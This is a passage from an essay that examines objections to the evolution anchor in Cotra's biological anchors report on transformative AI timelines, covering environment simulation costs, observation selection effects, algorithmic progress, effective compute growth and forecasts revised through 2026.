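The reductions total ten to thirteen orders of magnitude, so the final figure could be anywhere from 1e43 to 1e46. Erdil called the bound very loose but thought that was acceptable, because a generous limit is easier to defend for a process that nobody understands well. The bound is four orders of magnitude above Cotra's estimate, within the spread she allowed.

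Ahuja and Schmidt tried to lower this ceiling. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, replaces Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a human. One version divides the energy in a person's food by the computation the brain does, and the other uses only the energy the brain consumes. They reasoned that an average joule of sunlight supports less computation than a joule in a human, since much sunlight is reflected or warms the air. The resulting ceilings were about 2e40 FLOP for the body and 6e40 for the brain, both slightly below Cotra's 1e41.

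The change in efficiency cannot by itself explain such low ceilings. The Earth receives 4e24 joules a year, or 4e33 joules in a billion years. A person uses about 100 joules a second, so Cotra's figure of 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain gives 1e13 FLOP per joule. Converting all the energy at this rate gives 4e46 FLOP, about two million times the lower ceiling. Ahuja and Schmidt must therefore have counted only a small share of the energy or assumed a much less efficient brain. Their result depends mostly on that choice, so it is not a good reason to lower the anchor.

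An energy budget also does not answer Sempere's objection, whichever efficiency one uses. It limits the computation that living things can have done, including computation by immune systems and other non-neural cells. But simulating a physical process can take much more energy than the process itself, as Ahuja and Schmidt recognised. A glass of water at rest, for example, needs no energy supply and erases no information. It contains about 2.5e25 atoms, so even at Meandering Moose's rate of one FLOP per atom per second, simulating it would take more computation than all the animal brains in Cotra's estimate.

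## How much the objection matters beside other critiques and the record to 2026

The commenter who had made the graphics card calculation accepted that the environment might add six orders of magnitude, but thought this mattered "approximately zero". The commenter treated the evolution anchor as a loose upper bound, and said Cotra did too. On this view, if 1e41 FLOP would probably be enough, most of one's probability belongs below that figure, and raising it to 1e47 changes little. The commenter thought anyone whose case for AI this century would fail because of those six orders of magnitude was being "silly".

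Sempere replied that the anchor had been "a particularly forceful argument" for taking the risk from AI this century seriously, even for people who were otherwise very sceptical. Eli Lifland, another forecaster, thought Sempere had understated how much others relied on it, and cited Karnofsky's use of it as an upper bound. Karnofsky did mention the problem elsewhere, in a summary on his blog, Cold Takes, where he wrote that AI could take very long if training environments for some crucial tasks are hard to get, and that Cotra's report essentially doesn't model this. Shah agreed with the commenter that the anchor hardly matters, but objected to defending the estimate and then calling it unimportant only when the defence ran into trouble.

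There is some evidence that people relied on the report. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a survey by Clarke and McCaffary in which the report was the second most common source that people deferred to on AI timelines. But the survey covered the report as a whole, and many of those people may have had its 2050 median in mind.

Adding six orders of magnitude to the evolution anchor's compute estimate would lower that anchor's probability of transformative AI by 2100 to about 12%, but would lower Cotra's combined forecast by only about four percentage points. The objection therefore matters little to Cotra's forecast, as the commenter said, but it does matter to sceptics who accept only the evolution argument, as Sempere said.

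If someone uses the anchor only as a ceiling, the objection's effect depends on how they spread their probability below it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 1e23 FLOP to train, eighteen orders of magnitude below the ceiling. Spreading 90% evenly over that range puts 5% on each order of magnitude. Raising the ceiling by six orders of magnitude lowers that to 3.75%, so the chance that the next few orders of magnitude will be enough falls by a quarter. Few people would spread their probability so evenly, so the real effect is probably smaller.

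### Other reasons the ceiling might be too low

Jennifer Lin raised the environment problem in an April 2022 review of Cotra's report, four months before Sempere's post. The review won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. As Ahuja and Schmidt summarise it, Lin argued that rerunning evolution requires a complex environment, a space of brain designs to search, and a way to connect those brains to the environment, such as by simulating the relevant parts of bodies. She thought the environment might take a significant fraction of the total computation but gave no figure. She did not expect it to delay AI, given how good virtual reality already was.

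Lin's point about the search space is more damaging to the upper bound. An evolutionary algorithm can find only the designs that its programmers allow it to generate. Natural selection could act on any brain that DNA can build, including brains with complicated feedback loops and wiring that changes during an animal's life. Lin thought this space was much larger than the space of 2020 algorithms, and that nobody knows how to specify it. If programmers make the space too narrow, it may contain no general intelligence, however much computation they use, and if they make it too wide, the search may never find one.

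This problem is connected to Sempere's. Programmers who don't know which brain designs to allow could instead simulate DNA and growing cells, and let the designs emerge as they did in nature. But they would then need something like the molecular simulation that Meandering Moose estimated would take 1e60 FLOP, and that estimate was too low.

A reader of Lin's review replied that the history of AI makes it unlikely that the brain depends on a special design that current algorithms can't reach. The reader thought 5% was generous, compared with roughly 50% for Lin and 10% for Cotra. Lin agreed that they disagreed because they started from different assumptions, and said the question might therefore dominate the debate about timelines. Progress since 2022 supports the reader's view, but it shows that engineers can find good designs, not that a blind search would find them.

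Observation selection effects are another reason the ceiling might be too low. Observers like us can only find ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. If it evolves on one planet in a billion billion, Earth's history was a very lucky run, and most reruns of the same length would fail to produce intelligence.

Erdil tried to estimate the size of this effect with a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which intelligent life must pass through several very unlikely "hard steps". If there are *N* steps, the chance of completing them in a short time *T* is proportional to *T* to the power *N*. By Ahuja and Schmidt's account, one expanding civilisation arises for every 1e20 planets in Hanson's median scenario. Evolution would therefore have to run 20/*N* orders of magnitude longer to make success likely on a single planet. That is two orders of magnitude with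 ten hard steps, about three with six, and nearly seven with three. Erdil concluded that the correction was probably no more than six orders of magnitude.

The correction for luck makes the rerun of evolution longer, so it multiplies the computation for the environment as well as for the brains. If the environment raised the total to 1e47 FLOP and the correction were a factor of 1,000, the ceiling would be 1e50 FLOP.

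This argument has a good reply. In Hanson's model, hard steps should be roughly evenly spaced, about 300 million years apart on average. Erdil argued that the abilities that matter for general intelligence all developed within the last 10 million years, which is too quick for a hard step. If so, the anchor needs no correction. Shulman and Bostrom also pointed to octopuses, which use tools and have good memories, although their last common ancestor with humans lived about 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. If complex brains evolved more than once on Earth, their evolution can't be extremely improbable.

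Octopus intelligence may be a dead end, and nervous systems may have evolved only once. But Cotra's count starts with the first neurons, so earlier luck doesn't affect it, and the correction for her anchor is therefore probably small. However, Shulman and Bostrom found that evidence of this kind removes the problem either fully or only partly, depending on how observers should reason from their own existence, which is unsettled.

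### Reasons to expect AI sooner

Other critics thought the anchor deserved less weight because AI would need far less computation. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, cut its weight from 10% to 3% for two reasons. The first was that stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, is much more efficient than evolutionary algorithms because it calculates which way to adjust each parameter, whereas evolution relies on random changes and selection among them. The second was that AI systems can learn from what people already know, so they can skip large parts of evolution.

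Hobbhahn also thought that algorithmic progress halved the computation needed every 1.3 to 1.6 years, compared with 2 to 3.5 years in Cotra's report. These and other changes moved the median date at which developers could afford to train transformative AI from about 2052 to about 2036. The lower weight on evolution explains only part of the shift, since Hobbhahn also reduced the computation assumed for a model as capable as a human brain.

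These arguments don't conflict with Sempere's, since he never said that developers were likely to need as much computation as evolution used. Like Yagudin's reply, they strengthen the case for treating the evolution anchor as an upper bound only for people who already expect engineers to do much better than natural selection.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent early writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, he thought AI advanced through new paradigms, so the computation needed to reach human-level intelligence with 2020 algorithms was of little use in predicting when it would arrive. By analogy, no realistic amount of extra computation would have turned the chatbots of the 1960s into GPT-3. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) summarized his reply to Cotra as saying that neither of them knew the date, that her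 premises were clearly false, and that if he had to say which way she erred, her timelines were too long. If he is right, correcting the 1e41 estimate to account for the environment has little point.

The best reply, which Ahuja and Schmidt attribute partly to Carl Shulman, is that new algorithms mostly follow from more computation. Researchers fairly quickly find the best methods for the computation they have, so the amount of computation remains a useful guide even if the methods change. Events have mostly supported this. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander wrote that by 2026 there had been no paradigm shift of the kind he had understood Yudkowsky to predict. He still credited Yudkowsky with arguing that AI would arrive before the 2050s either way, because people would look for a new paradigm if the current one was slow.

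In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, one defender of the biological anchors called them the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others. The defender admitted there was very little evidence for one of the method's central assumptions, that the gap between natural and artificial designs is about the same in different fields.

The blogger Nostalgebraist objected on more practical grounds that the model, despite its many parts, depended on one or two numbers, mainly Moore's law, the long-running trend of cheaper computation. If that trend continues for long enough, people will have enough computation for almost anything, including a rerun of evolution. Nostalgebraist added, almost as an aside, that Cotra had based her forecast of algorithmic progress largely on one paper about image classifiers, and had spent her time on the wrong things. Alexander replied that every forecast has background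 assumptions and that Cotra's model was still useful for turning them into a date, though he thought the general point was correct. The aside about algorithmic progress turned out to matter more than Moore's law.

### Growth in effective compute since 2020

Effective compute is the computation available multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. Alexander wrote that Cotra and Davidson had expected it to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, and that it actually grew by a factor of about 10.7. He took these figures from a 2025 review by John Crox, who had compared Cotra's and Davidson's assumptions with data from Epoch AI.

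The 3.6 figure is easy to misread because the same retrospective also uses it for the measured growth in physical computation alone. Cotra's trends for spending, prices and algorithms after 2025 multiply to growth of only about 2.5 times a year, so her long-run forecast was even further from the measured rate.

Both forecasters came close on spending and the price of computation. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. Cotra had said this was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. Her main source found that the computation needed to match an older image classifier halved every 16 months, a gain of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly optimise for a task that nobody has achieved. That adjustment explains about a third of the error, measured in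 orders of magnitude. The rest arose because algorithms for the most advanced models improved much faster than those for image classifiers.

Alexander found that the choice of anchors hardly mattered. The highest and lowest roughly cancel out, and keeping only the most plausible one, a model the size of a human brain with feedback after hours or days, barely changes the result. (He gives the evolution anchor as 1e45 FLOP, but Cotra's figure is 1e41.) But his finding concerns the middle of the forecast, while the evolution anchor mainly affects the late dates.

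The training requirement also mattered more in Crox's review than Alexander's summary suggests. Correcting the growth rates moved Davidson's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Crox reached a date of about 2030 by also assuming that 2024 AI systems could already automate a few percent of AI research, which lowered the estimated training requirement by almost four orders of magnitude.

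The growth rate determines how many years an error in the anchor is worth.

| | Growth of 3.6 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One order of magnitude | 1.8 years | About 1 year |
| From 1e23 to 1e41 FLOP | 32 years | 17 to 18 years |
| Six more orders of magnitude for the environment | 11 years | 6 years |

At the faster rate, starting from GPT-3 in 2020, training compute would reach the evolution anchor in about 2037, and even a ceiling of 1e47 FLOP in the early 2040s. Accepting Sempere's objection would then add only about six years.

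But growth this fast can't simply continue for that long. In the data Crox used, spending on the largest training runs rose about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, if the largest run costs $1 billion now, the largest in ten years would cost almost $10 trillion. Crox expected growth in computation to slow by around 2030, when the next generation of systems would need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

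Algorithmic progress may slow too. Cotra assumed that it could lower the evolution requirement by at most five orders of magnitude, and at a threefold gain every year, it would reach that limit in ten and a half years. Her figure was a guess, but some limit must exist. Epoch AI also found that some important innovations help much more in large models than in small ones. One example is multi-query attention, which saves memory when a language model runs. If such innovations explain much of the recent progress, progress may slow when models stop growing so quickly.

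Epoch AI measures how much the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen. As Shah had pointed out, such gains may not apply to the environment, so faster algorithmic progress can make Sempere's objection more serious for the evolution anchor. Suppose the environment initially needs a hundred-thousandth as much computation as the brains. If the computation for the brains falls by two-thirds each year and the environment's stays the same, the two are equal after ten and a half years, and the environment takes most of the total from then on.

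### Forecasts in late 2026

Forecasters have mostly moved to earlier dates since Sempere's post, although the post gave a reason to put slightly more weight on later dates. Cotra shortened her median to 2040 in 2022. In January 2026, she gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 5% chance that it would outperform top human experts across the board. Within weeks she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. By the middle of the year, she also thought AI had probably overturned her prediction that it would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal, though she wrote on the blog that this was more ambiguous than she had first assumed.

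Sempere's own group, Sentinel, has moved the same way. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (November 2026) reported that Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Commenting on Yudkowsky's post, a writer who is evidently Karnofsky puts the chance of transformative AI by about 2031 at more than 50%.

They may still be too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

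If Sentinel is right about 2028, the compute needed to simulate evolution will have made no difference to the date. Starting from 1e23 FLOP, growth of 10.7 times a year gives about 2e31 FLOP after eight years, which is close to Cotra's short-horizon anchor and almost ten orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. Developers would have succeeded by training on human data and on environments far simpler than nature. Their success would not show that 1e41 FLOP is enough to rerun evolution, because nobody would have tried to do so.

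One defence of Cotra's later dates is that her definition of transformative AI is very demanding. It requires world economic growth to accelerate tenfold, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%, enough to double the economy in about four years. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post thought a median of about 2050 was still reasonable by this standard, and gave 2045 as their own.

This is a fair warning against treating forecasts of superhuman AI as forecasts of an economic explosion. But the definition of transformative AI concerns what the software could do if people used it everywhere it was profitable, and Cotra was estimating when someone could afford to train it, so slow adoption would not count against an early date. The defence works only if AI that outperforms experts would not speed up growth that much even when widely used, perhaps because building factories and running experiments takes time. Hobbhahn,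 who by the end of 2023 had a median of 2030 or earlier for artificial general intelligence, was unsure about this and had no settled view on when transformative AI would follow.
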